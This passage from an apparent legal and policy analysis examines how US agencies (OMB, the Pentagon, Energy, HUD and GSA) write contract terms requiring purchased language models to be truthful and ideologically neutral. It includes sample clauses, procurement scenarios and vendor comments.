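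The one real advantage of holding the weights is that the vendor can't change the model without the office noticing. But an office that needs a fixed model can choose an open-weight model or ask the vendor to keep a named version available.

### When the vendor is not the developer

Agencies often buy AI from resellers, integrators that build software around a model, or platforms that offer several models. OMB warns that what an agency can learn through such a vendor depends on whether the model's developer is willing to cooperate.

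A reseller may have only the right to sell access to a model. It can forward the public card, but it didn't train the model and may never have seen the internal tests. The developer has no contract with the government and may not be obliged to answer the reseller's questions. SpaceXAI lists several outside gateways to Grok 4.6, including Snowflake and Databricks. If a company builds a product through one of these gateways and sells it through a reseller, the gateway, the company and the reseller all sit between the developer and the military user.

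Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) points out that the disclosure duty applies to contractors that offer agencies products using LLMs. Before bidding, a careful reseller will therefore get the developer to promise it the same documents, though a small reseller may lack the bargaining power. In that case, the developer could send confidential material straight to the government, which would also keep its trade secrets from a company that may sell its competitors' models.

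OMB tells agencies to take these difficulties into account, but it still requires them to get enough information to determine whether the model complies. The better reading is that a vendor's position affects where the information comes from, and that an office short of documents should do more of its own testing or buy from someone else. An office that took the guidance as permission to ask resellers for less would know least about the products that the most companies have had a chance to alter.

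### Matching the request to the purchase

The choice of documents should start with the model's planned use, which determines which principle matters more and which errors would do harm. A model that drafts meeting notes needs little documentation beyond the minimum. Public exposure is another reason to ask for more, and OMB says agencies may decide that public-facing models need additional documentation. But a partisan answer on an internal platform like GenAI.mil could reach more people than one on a little-used public website.

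Each request also creates work for the vendors who prepare the documents and the officials who read them, and a long list favors large companies with staff for such work. If an office can't say what it would do differently depending on the answer, the item probably doesn't belong on the form.

#### A tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents

Suppose a military security team wants a tool that turns alerts and log entries into short incident summaries. The designated official has found that the tool isn't part of a national security system. A software company built it on another developer's model and sells it directly. OMB expects truth-seeking to matter more for this kind of tool.

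The likely harms are that the summary invents a detail, omits one, or presents a guess about the attacker as fact. Filters matter here because the safeguards developers add to stop people from using models for hacking could also react to attack code and keep the tool from describing an attack properly. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless requests in the company's own hacking test, but the office needs to know how the model inside this tool responds to such requests.

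The requiring activity could select:

- the acceptable use policy, with confirmation that it permits the analysis of malware and attack records;
- the card for the exact model version in the tool;
- a user guide that explains when analysts should check a summary against the logs;
- a feedback channel suitable for sensitive incident details;
- the steps taken to keep summaries tied to the records, with error rates on incident reports if the company has them;
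- the system instructions for missing or conflicting evidence;
- the types of content that the filters block, including attack code;
- scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions;
- a feature that links each statement to a log entry;
- the software company's own changes to the model; and
- the countries in which the developer trained the model.

The question about countries is on the list because the tool may have to name a foreign government as a suspect. The office can leave out political prompt pairs, red-teaming for political bias and changes made for foreign regulations, since none of them is likely to affect its decision.

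#### A public recruiting chatbot bought through a reseller

Suppose a recruiting command plans to buy a chatbot for its public website from a reseller, and another company built the chatbot on a large developer's model. Applicants will ask about bonuses, medical standards and how long they must serve, and someone could make a life-changing decision based on a wrong answer. Some visitors will ask about wars, presidents or the military's policies on race and sex, and a few will try to get an embarrassing reply to post online. Both principles matter, so nearly all of OMB's list is relevant.

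The command can save time by sorting its requests according to who is able to answer them. From the developer, either through the reseller or in confidence, it should ask for:

- the acceptable use policy and the card for the exact model version;
- the training steps that affected factuality;
- the developer's system prompt and the types of output its filters restrict;
- bias evaluations with their method, topics and direction, in Spanish as well as English if the chatbot will answer in both;
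- accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions;
- red-teaming for bias, including failures that remain unfixed; and
- development abroad and changes for foreign regulations, where these affect the answers.

From the reseller and the company that built the chatbot, it should ask for:

- every prompt, filter and round of fine-tuning that either of them added;
- guidance on the website that tells applicants to confirm the terms of service with a recruiter;
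- a report button that the public can use, and a named person who forwards reports to the developer; and
- controls that let the command add instructions, limit answers about benefits to current official documents and show the source.

The command should also keep a copy of its own instructions to the chatbot. It will want the service to look attractive, and an instruction to stay positive could lead the model to play down the length of an enlistment. None of the vendors' documents would reveal that problem, because it would come from the command's own instructions.

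If the reseller returns only the public card and the acceptable use policy, the command could invite the developer to send the rest directly, look for a seller with better access, or test the finished chatbot more thoroughly. More testing would cover some of the gap in the bias evaluations but wouldn't reveal a hidden prompt. For a chatbot that speaks to the public for the military, the undisclosed prompts and filters would be a good reason to choose another product.

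## Writing the solicitation and the contract

Once the requiring activity has chosen its documents, the contracting officer must write that choice into the solicitation and the contract. The Pentagon memo provides template instructions for the solicitation, telling vendors which documents to submit, and template language for the contract's statement of work or performance work statement. Components can change the wording of both templates but can't leave the subject out.

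### What belongs in each document

Instructions in a solicitation normally apply only to the competition. If an office asks for bias test results only there, it will get them once, for the version the vendor offers. To get results for later versions, it also has to put the request in the statement of work. Similarly, if a vendor promises in its proposal to repeat its bias tests every quarter, the office may be unable to enforce that promise unless the contract repeats it or incorporates the proposal.

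Harper reports that the memo also advises drafters to define the key terms, tell vendors clearly what to submit, and make the documents a formal part of the proposal.

Definitions matter most for neutrality, because an office that copies the principle from the OMB memo also copies the undefined words "partisan" and "ideological dogmas". The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations similarly called the requirements in GSA's draft clause "ill-defined". Less political words need definitions too. "The model" could mean the version that officials tested or whatever version the vendor is running that month. The principle also allows a developer to build in a judgment that is "readily accessible" to the user, a phrase that could cover anything from a notice in the chat window to a page on the company's website that a military network blocks.

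An earlier memorandum on buying AI, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also requires agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements". For each document, the solicitation can specify which model version the document must describe, set a deadline, and say whether the developer may send confidential parts directly to the government. It should also tell vendors what to do if a document doesn't exist. Otherwise one vendor may submit a blog post in place of a model card while another leaves the item blank, and officials will have to decide which is acceptable when they already know which vendor the decision will help.

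When the documents are part of the proposal, officials can read them before choosing a vendor and have a reason to reject an offer that omits them. The contracting officer can also incorporate them into the contract, so that the vendor has to deliver a model that matches the card it submitted.

The form of the work description affects the vendor's duty. A statement of work might require the vendor to run bias tests and submit the results, while a performance work statement might set a maximum error rate on the office's own questions. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), OMB strongly encourages performance work statements and similar techniques for AI. These suit the two principles in one respect, since users care more about the answers than about the vendor's procedures. But enforcing a required result depends on a reliable test, and NIST officials told GAO that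 well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet. Most offices will probably need to specify some procedures as well as results.

### Checking compliance or scoring offers

The solicitation must also tell vendors how officials will use the documents. Under the OMB memo, officials use them mainly to confirm that a model complies "sufficiently" with the principles. A footnote also allows agencies to use them more broadly to evaluate offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors.

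Suppose three vendors offer a staff chatbot, and all submit the required documents, which show no violations. If the office only checks compliance, all three pass, and it chooses among them on price and usefulness. If it also scores neutrality and accuracy, a vendor with better evidence of them gets credit and might win despite a higher price.

Scoring gives vendors a reason to do more than the minimum, but officials may end up rewarding the vendor with the best-written documents or the easiest tests. They can't compare the bias rate SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.5 with another developer's result on different questions. A vendor that reports no result could also look better than one that reports a poor result, unless the solicitation says how officials will treat missing evidence.

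A fairer method is to put the same questions to every product. The Department of the Interior tells its technical evaluators to test AI products during the evaluation as far as feasible. Testing requires people who know what to test. Officials on one Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) project told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they had too little technical expertise.

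The Pentagon has a particular reason to consider scoring, because Hegseth's January strategy made objectivity benchmarks a primary procurement criterion. An office that wants to rank vendors on such a benchmark needs an evaluation factor for it in the solicitation, and asking for documents isn't enough. None of the three attachments Harper describes is a set of evaluation factors, so the office would probably have to write its own. That effort seems worthwhile for a public chatbot or a platform with a million users, but a compliance check should be enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes.

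### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy has published an example of finished contract language, a clause of about three pages titled "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles (APR 2026)". Contracting officers must insert it in the contracts that the department's May letter covers. Crowell & Moring described OMB's guidance as only requiring vendors to provide information about how an LLM is built, trained and modified. Energy's clause requires much of that information and also requires vendors to make promises about how the system will behave. It applies to every AI system under the contract, while OMB lets agencies decide whether to cover models other than LLMs.

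The instructions above the clause mention only service contracts, including those for information technology services that involve AI. The letter also covers goods, so a contracting officer who buys AI software as a product has to rely on the letter instead.

#### Neutral default behavior

Energy defines ideological neutrality by the system's default answers, which must not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, an ideology or a viewpoint. This is the clause's largest departure from the OMB memo, in which developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. Energy's definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers a lean that the model picked up from its training text without anyone at the company noticing. (The letter's own list of definitions still uses OMB's wording, intent included, but the vendor signs the clause and not the letter.)

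This helps the buyer, because officials can examine a model's answers far more easily than a developer's motives. But the promise is demanding for the vendor. A reseller, for example, would be responsible for a bias that it didn't create and may be unable to remove. Some vendors might raise their prices to cover that risk, or decide not to bid.

A later paragraph is stricter still because it omits the word "systematically". Unless a user explicitly requests a perspective, default responses must not "promote or disadvantage" any party, ideology or viewpoint. Read literally, that rule prohibits even a single slanted answer. A court or contracting officer might read the two passages together and look for a pattern of slanted answers, but a vendor can't count on that.

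"Viewpoint" is also a very broad word. Some people believe the moon landings were faked, and a truthful answer about Apollo 11 puts that viewpoint at a disadvantage. The clause also requires factual answers but has no rule for when the two duties conflict. The sensible reading is that a true statement never counts as bias, but one more sentence in the clause would have made that explicit.

The Energy Department's exceptions are also narrower. Under the OMB memo, a developer may build in a partisan judgment if the user prompts it or can readily find it. Energy makes an exception only when a user explicitly asks for a perspective, so a company can't excuse a partisan instruction by publishing it.

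#### Factual grounding

Energy is more lenient on truth-seeking than OMB, whose version of the principle requires LLMs to be truthful, with no margin of error. Energy asks for a system "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate outputs. The vendor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote such outputs, including curated data sources, appropriate benchmarks and safeguards against fabricated content, so one wrong answer doesn't breach the warranty. The vendor must also document the subjects on which the system is less reliable, warn users about them, and not present its outputs as a replacement for human judgment in decisions with legal or significant effects.

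A vendor can honestly sign this promise even though every current model makes mistakes. Signing is harder for a reseller, because the warranty covers how the system "has been developed" and the reseller didn't develop it. A careful reseller would want the same warranty from the developer first.

Energy judges truthfulness mainly by the vendor's process and neutrality by the model's answers. One might expect the reverse, because officials can check many factual answers against a reliable source, while reasonable people disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question looks like.

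#### Bias testing and yearly re-verification

The OMB memo lets agencies ask for the results of bias tests a vendor has conducted, while the Energy Department requires the vendor to conduct them. The tests must be reasonably designed to detect ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. The vendor must update them periodically and give the government a summary on request.

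The clause doesn't make clear who writes the test questions. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which seems to combine two drafts. A vendor that writes the questions can avoid subjects on which its model does badly, but if the government writes them, the vendor can't estimate the cost of testing until it knows roughly how many there will be. A military office that borrows this paragraph should specify which of the two writes the questions and how many there will be.

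The vendor must also re-verify the system's compliance every year, or on another schedule the government sets. The OMB memo does not require this. The vendor has to keep records of its methods and results on bias, accuracy in subjects relevant to the government's use, and how the system handles ambiguous and straightforward prompts. But the vendor is checking its own product and sends the contracting officer a summary only on request.

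An annual check could also miss several versions of a model, since Grok 4.6 had a successor within weeks. The clause lets the government set a different schedule, so an office can require a new check for each new version.

#### Documentation and notice of changes

The vendor must keep its documentation current throughout the contract at no additional cost. It must also give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. The OMB memo only advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures.

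Energy's notice rule covers changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies and content moderation settings, but not system prompts. Elsewhere the clause lists "system prompts and safety policies" as separate items, so a vendor could argue that it may rewrite a prompt without telling anyone. This gap is serious because xAI's prompt updates in 2025 were enough to shift Grok's political answers. The rule also doesn't set a notice period, so an email the night before a change might satisfy it.

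#### Subcontractors

A flow-down clause requires the main contractor to put the same term in its subcontracts. The OMB memo doesn't contain one. Energy wants its clause to reach "all subcontractors at all tiers", which makes sense where the developer, the integrator and the reseller are separate companies. Without a flow-down, the company that signs the contract might be responsible to the government for a bias test that only the developer can run properly.

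But Energy put this requirement in the instructions above the clause, and the clause itself doesn't mention subcontractors. If a contracting officer copies only the clause into a contract, the vendor can reasonably argue that it never agreed to pass the terms on, so the requirement should be in the clause itself.

"All subcontractors" is also too broad, because it includes firms that only train staff to use the chatbot and have no model to test. A large developer that sells access on standard commercial terms may also deny that it is a subcontractor, or refuse to change its terms for a small reseller. A more practical version would cover any company that supplies or modifies the model, its prompts or its filters, and would let the main contractor meet the duty with equivalent written commitments from the developer.

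### Adaptable templates or a fixed clause

Most of the problems in the Energy Department's clause are drafting mistakes that the department could correct. It is harder to decide whether a department should have one mandatory clause at all.

A fixed clause helps contracting officers who know little about AI. Officials at all five agencies GAO studied said limited access to technical experts made buying AI harder and agency-vetted contract terms would help. VA officials wanted standard government-wide language on information security. Vendors benefit too, since they can review the text once and arrange their subcontracts to match. If every contract requires the same test, the department can also compare the results. A fixed clause also prevents contracting officers from conceding it in negotiations with large developers, because they have no power to change it.

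The case for adaptable language is that LLM products differ widely. Energy's clause requires tests for political bias even for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where such bias will rarely matter. A recruiting chatbot needs those tests and may need stricter accuracy terms than Energy's. Fixed language also becomes outdated. The same VA officials who wanted government-wide language said this had happened to their own department's standard AI language.

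GAO's example of Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, supports writing clear requirements but doesn't necessarily support a fixed clause. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. An office can write clear requirements for a single purchase, and Energy's clause shows that standard language can also be unclear. GAO's evidence is also indirect, because it comes from 13 AI purchases under contracts and agreements that agencies awarded by February 2025, before the executive order.

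The Department of the Interior gives contracting officers a list of outcomes and lets them write the terms, with help from the department's lawyers where needed. It refers them to OMB's appendix for the two principles. This leaves even more to the individual officer than the Pentagon's templates do. Interior is more specific about new versions. It advises requiring vendors to meet performance standards before they deploy a new version, or to return to the previous one if the new one fails. That would be a useful addition to Energy's clause, which requires notice of a change but doesn't give the government a right to refuse it.

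The Department of Housing and Urban Development announced in May that it divides its terms among five clauses covering privacy and data, disclosure of AI use, dependence on one vendor, testing, and high-impact systems (HUD, 2026). Separate clauses let a department revise its testing terms without reopening the rest. HUD uses the clauses only above the micro-purchase threshold, the price below which agencies can buy with very little paperwork. OMB's rule has no minimum price, so HUD needs some other way to put the principles into a one-dollar chatbot license.

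According to a machine-written summary posted with HUD's notice, the clauses require contractors to get written permission before using any AI system and to submit documents on it within ten business days of the award or of discovering the use. Contractors must also announce new features and updates at least 30 days ahead. A fixed period is clearer than Energy's "advance" notice, but it could conflict with Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting new models, because a vendor would have to notify the Pentagon before the release to meet the goal.

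HUD's *AI Technical Requirements* also shows how detailed standard requirements can go wrong. In it, HUD asks vendors for examples of how a model's parameters change in response to a query, but an ordinary LLM's parameters are set during training and don't change when a user types a question. HUD also asks for bias audits that compare results across protected attributes, which normally means traits such as race and sex. These audits don't cover political viewpoint, so a model could pass one and still favor a party.

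Fixing some parts of the contract and leaving others open seems better than fixing all of them or none. Definitions, the basic list of documents, the notice period and the duty to bind subcontractors depend little on what the product does, and an office gains nothing by writing its own. Test topics, error limits and extra documents depend on the use, so the requiring activity should choose them. The Pentagon's templates could work this way if each military department edited them once and told its offices which parts they may change. If every office edits every paragraph, a vendor could face dozens of versions within one department.

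Variation would at least be useful if the Pentagon learned which versions worked. GAO found in April that the department's policies didn't require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases. It recommended that they do so, including on contract clauses, and the department agreed.

### Turning a vague sentence into a duty that officials can check

Suppose a draft statement of work for a staff chatbot contains the sentence "The model shall be ideologically neutral." Nobody can tell from this what the vendor must do or how an official would find out whether the vendor had done it. A better version might read:

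> When a user asks about a political subject without requesting a particular view, the Product will not favor either major political party in accuracy, detail, tone or willingness to answer. A correct statement of fact does not count as favoring a party. "The Product" means the model version named in this contract, together with every system prompt, filter and tool that the Contractor delivers with it. Before the Product enters service, and before the Contractor changes the model version, its training, its system prompts or its filters, the Government will test it with 200 pairs of questions, each pair differing only in the party named. The Government will score the answers under the guide in Attachment A. The Product passes if it favors the Democratic Party in no more than 10 pairs and the Republican Party in no more than 10 pairs. The Contractor will give the Government access for this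 test at least 15 business days before the Product or the change enters service. The Contractor will disclose every standing instruction it or the developer has given the model about political subjects.

"The model" has become "the Product" because the user sees the combined effect of the model, the prompts and the filters. A neutral model with a slanted prompt would satisfy the original sentence but still give the user slanted answers.

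This wording defines "ideologically neutral" as equal treatment of the two parties in four respects. An official can compare two answers to see whether one is longer, more hostile or less accurate, or whether the model refused one of the requests. The opening words let users ask for a one-sided speech. The sentence on correct facts settles the conflict that Energy's clause leaves open, so the vendor doesn't have to pretend that both parties are equally accurate on every question.

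The limit of 10 pairs replaces an unstated standard of perfection. It applies to each party separately because scattered mistakes in both directions are a different problem from a consistent lean toward one party. With these example numbers, a product that favors one party in 3% of such questions would fail about one test in 25, and one that does so in 10% would pass fewer than one in 100. An office that chooses other numbers should work out the equivalent rates.

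The government writes and runs the test, which avoids the confusion in Energy's clause over who writes it. GAO reports that OMB's April 2025 memorandum advised agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations inaccessible to vendors, since a vendor that has seen the questions could tune its model to them. The vendor does get the scoring guide, because it needs to know what standard it has agreed to meet.

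The 15 business days give officials time to run the test but take up about three weeks of Hegseth's 30-day goal, so an office should have its questions ready before a new model comes out. The list of changes includes system prompts, which Energy's notice rule omits. An office would probably want an exception for urgent security fixes.

The last sentence requires disclosure of standing instructions because a test can miss them. For example, a developer might have told the model to avoid a subject that none of the 400 questions mentions. Disclosure also addresses the part of the OMB principle about what developers do intentionally, which a test of answers can't establish. A reseller will need the developer's cooperation to meet this requirement.

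The new wording is easier to check partly because it covers less. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still lean to one side on abortion or affirmative action. The executive order's example of a dogma is DEI, which is an issue rather than a party. The office can add question pairs on issues, although it is harder to write two questions that differ only in their side of an argument than two that differ only in a party's name. It should also keep OMB's general statement of the principle in the contract, since the OMB memo requires contract terms that cover the whole principle.

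The contract then has to specify how far passing the test satisfies the general statement. If it doesn't, a vendor that passes could still face a claim that its model is partisan, and would have gained little from agreeing to be tested. If passing were complete proof of compliance, the government would have no remedy for a bias that its 200 pairs missed. A reasonable compromise is to treat a passing result as proof of compliance on the tested subjects until the product changes, and to let the government add new subjects with notice.

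## How strictly to word the duty: the General Services Administration's clause

Any office that edits the Pentagon's templates has to decide how much a vendor should promise about a model's answers. The General Services Administration (GSA) worked on the same question for much of 2026 and changed its position twice. GSA arranges contracts for other agencies, including the Pentagon. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalog of commercial products and services. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA intends its AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for the Schedule and its other government-wide contracts, so the clause's wording could affect far more purchases than a single department's clause does.

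GSA published a first draft on March 6, a revision on June 17 that made the duty of neutrality stricter, and a final text around October 1 that almost removed it. The final text has an effective date of October 19, the day before the date on the Pentagon memo.

### Three versions of the promise

The table compares what each version required under the two principles. The March wording comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June wording comes from *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), in which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government vendors, quotes the draft and objects to it paragraph by paragraph. Will quotes the October wording.

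| | March 6 draft | June 17 revision | Text effective October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "make commercial efforts to ensure" | "ensure" | "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" |
| Factual answers | "must be truthful" | "must be truthful" | "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
| Neutrality | "neutral, nonpartisan tool"; names DEI as a dogma | "neutral, nonpartisan tool"; doesn't name DEI | No stated duty |
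| Deliberate bias | Contractor must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments | Contractor must not "intentionally introduce or embed" them | No stated ban |
| Government testing | Its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Its own benchmarks | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The March draft was stricter in some ways than the OMB memo. OMB had dropped "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle in December, and GSA put it back. GSA also applied the principles to every AI system and left out OMB's exception for judgments that the user requests or can readily find. The words "commercial efforts" softened these requirements, since the contractor only had to try to meet them. That wording fits oddly with the ban on deliberate bias, because avoiding a deliberate act takes no effort.

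GSA also changed who had to obey that ban, from developers in OMB's version to "the Contractor", which may be a reseller. A reseller that unknowingly sold a model with a hidden partisan instruction wouldn't itself have broken GSA's version of the ban. But another paragraph of the March draft made the reseller responsible for any company whose AI system it supplied.

In June, GSA narrowed much of the clause but removed the words "commercial efforts". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that only the neutrality terms became stricter, and warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices. GSA also listed ways a contractor might embed a partisan judgment: the choice of training data, fine-tuning, the documents a model retrieves, system prompts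 and other settings.

The October text drops both the neutrality requirement and the ban. It also weakens the duty about facts, removing the word "truthful" and changing "historical accuracy" to "accuracy". The drafting is a little careless. After the part about reasonable efforts, a second "must", as worded, requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA presumably meant that the model should do so, but a contracting officer could argue that the "reasonable efforts" limit doesn't apply to this part.

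Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists any (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). To find out what the phrase means, a contractor must consult the 2025 executive order or the OMB memo, which differ on whether to name DEI. The government also keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", although the clause does not forbid models from producing it.

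### What the critics asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June version. The commenters disagreed about what was wrong with it, and many of the companies worried more about who would be responsible for a model than about neutrality.

EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn jointly asked GSA to delete the principles and keep the clause's privacy and security terms. They called the principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. They noted, for example, that GSA hadn't explained how a developer should implement or measure "historical accuracy", "scientific inquiry" or "objectivity". They also argued that enforcing an undefined idea of neutrality could make models less accurate and less safe.

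The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted a weaker promise, of "commercially reasonable efforts". It argued that no vendor, however careful, can guarantee truthful answers, because every current LLM sometimes invents facts. For neutrality, it wanted objective criteria or a reference to an established evaluation method. It also asked GSA to hold contractors liable only for bias connected to something they themselves had done or failed to do. Most of its members integrate or use other companies' models, and it said they can't control how developers train them.

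The coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. This would help small resellers, because the government has far more bargaining power than they do. But it would probably favor large developers, and GSA would have to keep the list up to date as companies release new models.

*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (ACT, 2026) presents the view of small and medium-sized technology companies. ACT mainly objected that a contractor could lose its contract over a test it had never seen. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal its methods unless it used the results against the contractor. ACT accepted that a vendor who knows the exact questions might train its model to pass them, so it asked only for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign the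 contract.

ACT also objected to the ban on deliberate bias, arguing that it would put virtually every LLM in violation because every developer intentionally selects training data. That reading seems too broad. The June draft banned embedding partisan judgments through the selection of data, and a developer that leaves out spam isn't making a partisan judgment. But some ordinary choices are harder to classify. If a developer excludes a website because it often publishes false stories about vaccines, the site's readers may well call the decision ideological.

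ACT's point about open-weight models is stronger. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on a free model can't find out what the original developer intended, so it can't honestly promise that nobody embedded a political view in the weights.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the large technology companies had somewhat different concerns. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The company said that it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does, and that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

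Nvidia objected to the duties that contractors would have to pass on to the publishers of open models, because a publisher may never deal with the government or see its data. A publisher couldn't fulfill those duties, so the rule would in effect exclude its models from government work. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta, Google, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies also signed a July letter defending open-weight models.

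Another contractors' association, PSC (2026), likewise called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. It also asked for a clearer scope and a phased start.

GSA gave most of these groups part of what they wanted. It removed the list of principles, as EPIC and its partners had wanted, and gave the coalition an efforts standard. The terms that contractors must pass on now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's position. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it.

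The last change makes the clause less effective at promoting truthfulness. A developer that publishes open weights and never handles government data may have no duty under the clause, even though it is best able to reduce errors that come from training.

A GSA spokesperson explained the changes only briefly, saying the agency was using the comments to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify definitions and obligations, and "improve commercial workability". The spokesperson didn't mention neutrality, so it is unclear whether GSA came to see the principles as unworkable or only as poor contract language.

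Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, took the first view. She greeted the removal of the phrase with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. She also noted that GSA's options are limited while the executive order is in force.

### Is "neutral" too vague for a contract?

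If the duty is left undefined, the meaning of "neutral" depends on the official who applies it. The coalition expected contracting officers to enforce it inconsistently. ACT added that the tests could change with a new administration, or because an official was unhappy with how a company had negotiated. A vendor that can't tell what will count as partisan has a reason to adjust its model to please whoever is in office. If enough vendors did so, the rule would make AI more political, contrary to its purpose.

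There is little direct evidence that this would happen. ACT cited the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic as a sign that arbitrary decisions are more than a theoretical risk. But that dispute was about limits on how the military may use a model, so it is weak evidence of how officials would judge political answers.

The government has a reasonable case for some such rule. The executive order presents the principles as conditions the government sets as a buyer, and a federal chatbot that favored any political party would be a misuse of public money. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes GSA's June terms as following through on OMB's guidance, which agencies can't ignore.

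Supporters can also reply that contracts often use general words. A builder may have to work "in a workmanlike manner", and a court can decide whether a crooked wall meets that standard. No drafter can list every way a model might be partisan, and a vendor could comply with a very precise definition while slanting the answers on every subject the definition left out.

This reply works better for truthfulness than for neutrality. "Workmanlike" has a fairly settled meaning because builders have shared practices that an expert witness can describe. People also broadly agree on how to check a date or a regulation, so a contract can use "accurate" without much further definition. But AI companies have no shared practice for answering a question about abortion neutrally. Two fair-minded experts could disagree about whether an answer was balanced, and a contractor could hardly predict which of them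 a contracting officer would believe.

That suggests GSA was right to keep a duty about accuracy and drop the general command to be neutral. But it also kept two of the three terms that EPIC's group criticized, "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity", and the remaining phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is at least as vague as anything GSA removed.

Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She worried that officials might label some content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought that an administration could still read "objectivity" broadly to push a vendor, but that the shorter clause left less room for political abuse. This assessment seems fair. A vendor can now answer a complaint about its efforts by showing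 what it did. But the government can stop using a model at any time, so a vendor may still feel pressure to pass a test that the clause does not require it to pass.

### One biased answer under three legal standards

Suppose an Air Force employee asks a staff chatbot to explain the debate over a wealth tax. The chatbot gives four detailed arguments for the tax and one weak argument against it. Every sentence is accurate. The developer gave the model no instructions about taxes, and the imbalance came from its training text. The Air Force bought the chatbot from a reseller that didn't change it.

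#### A guaranteed result

If the reseller has promised that the chatbot will give neutral answers, this answer breaks the promise, even though nobody intended the imbalance and the reseller couldn't have prevented it. The Air Force only has to show that the answer favored one side.

This standard is the simplest for the buyer to apply, and it makes the paid vendor responsible for bias. But an LLM can give different answers to the same question, so no vendor can promise that every answer will be balanced. As with Energy's clause, some vendors may raise their prices or not bid, and if the cautious ones don't bid, the government will have to choose from the less careful ones.

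A contract can reduce this problem by setting a measured limit, such as a maximum number of failures on a set of question pairs. The wealth tax answer would then count as one failure toward that limit.

GSA's June draft came close to a full guarantee. It required the contractor to ensure that the LLM was "developed and monitored in accordance with" the principles. The reseller could argue that a single bad answer doesn't prove bad development, and that a model doesn't "manipulate" a response when the imbalance is accidental. The Air Force would reply that the same paragraph required the LLM to "be" neutral. Both arguments are plausible, and a contract should settle a point this important.

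#### A ban on intentional encoding

If a rule forbids only deliberate bias, the answer doesn't violate it, because nobody meant to favor the tax. The Air Force therefore has no claim against anyone over its one-sided chatbot.

Even if someone at the developer had wanted the model to support the tax, the Air Force would need to prove it. A system prompt that told the model to praise wealth taxes would be strong evidence. Instructions to the people who graded answers during fine-tuning would also help, but the government may never see them. The model's answer alone would prove little, since the same words could have appeared by accident.

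The ban may also discourage developers from looking for bias. A developer that never tests its model on tax questions can truthfully say it didn't know about the imbalance. One that tests, finds the imbalance and releases the model anyway has a weaker defense, because it chose to leave the bias in, even though it didn't create it on purpose.

The ban is fairer to vendors than a guarantee because vendors control what they intend. It also fits the executive order's main target, companies that put an ideology ahead of accuracy. It works best if vendors must also disclose their standing instructions, which give the government some evidence to examine.

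#### Reasonable efforts

Under this standard, whether a vendor broke its promise depends on what it did before and after a biased answer, not on that answer alone. A vendor that tested the model on political subjects, corrected the problems it found and responded to users' reports probably kept its promise despite the poor answer, while one that ignored months of user reports about the same imbalance probably didn't.

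This seems the most sensible standard for faults that nobody can fully eliminate, but "reasonable" also needs a definition. GSA's March draft asked for "commercial efforts", the coalition proposed "commercially reasonable efforts", and the final text requires "reasonable efforts". The word "commercial" gives a vendor more room to argue that a precaution would have cost too much, but American courts don't distinguish consistently between such phrases. An office can avoid much of the dispute by naming the minimum steps, such as a bias test before each new version and a reply to every user report within ten days.

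GSA's October wording fits the wealth tax case poorly for two further reasons. First, it requires efforts toward accuracy and objectivity but not neutrality. Every sentence in the answer was accurate, so the Air Force would have to argue that objectivity includes giving each side a fair hearing. Second, the required efforts concern how the contractor designs, trains and configures the LLM, and this reseller did none of those things. The reseller could argue that it made every effort it could by choosing a reputable developer and passing on complaints.

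An office can use different standards for different requirements. It could ban hidden political instructions outright, require reasonable efforts on accuracy, and set a measured limit for the few political subjects it plans to test. Each company would then be making promises it can keep, although the contract would be longer.

### Which wording applies to a Pentagon order

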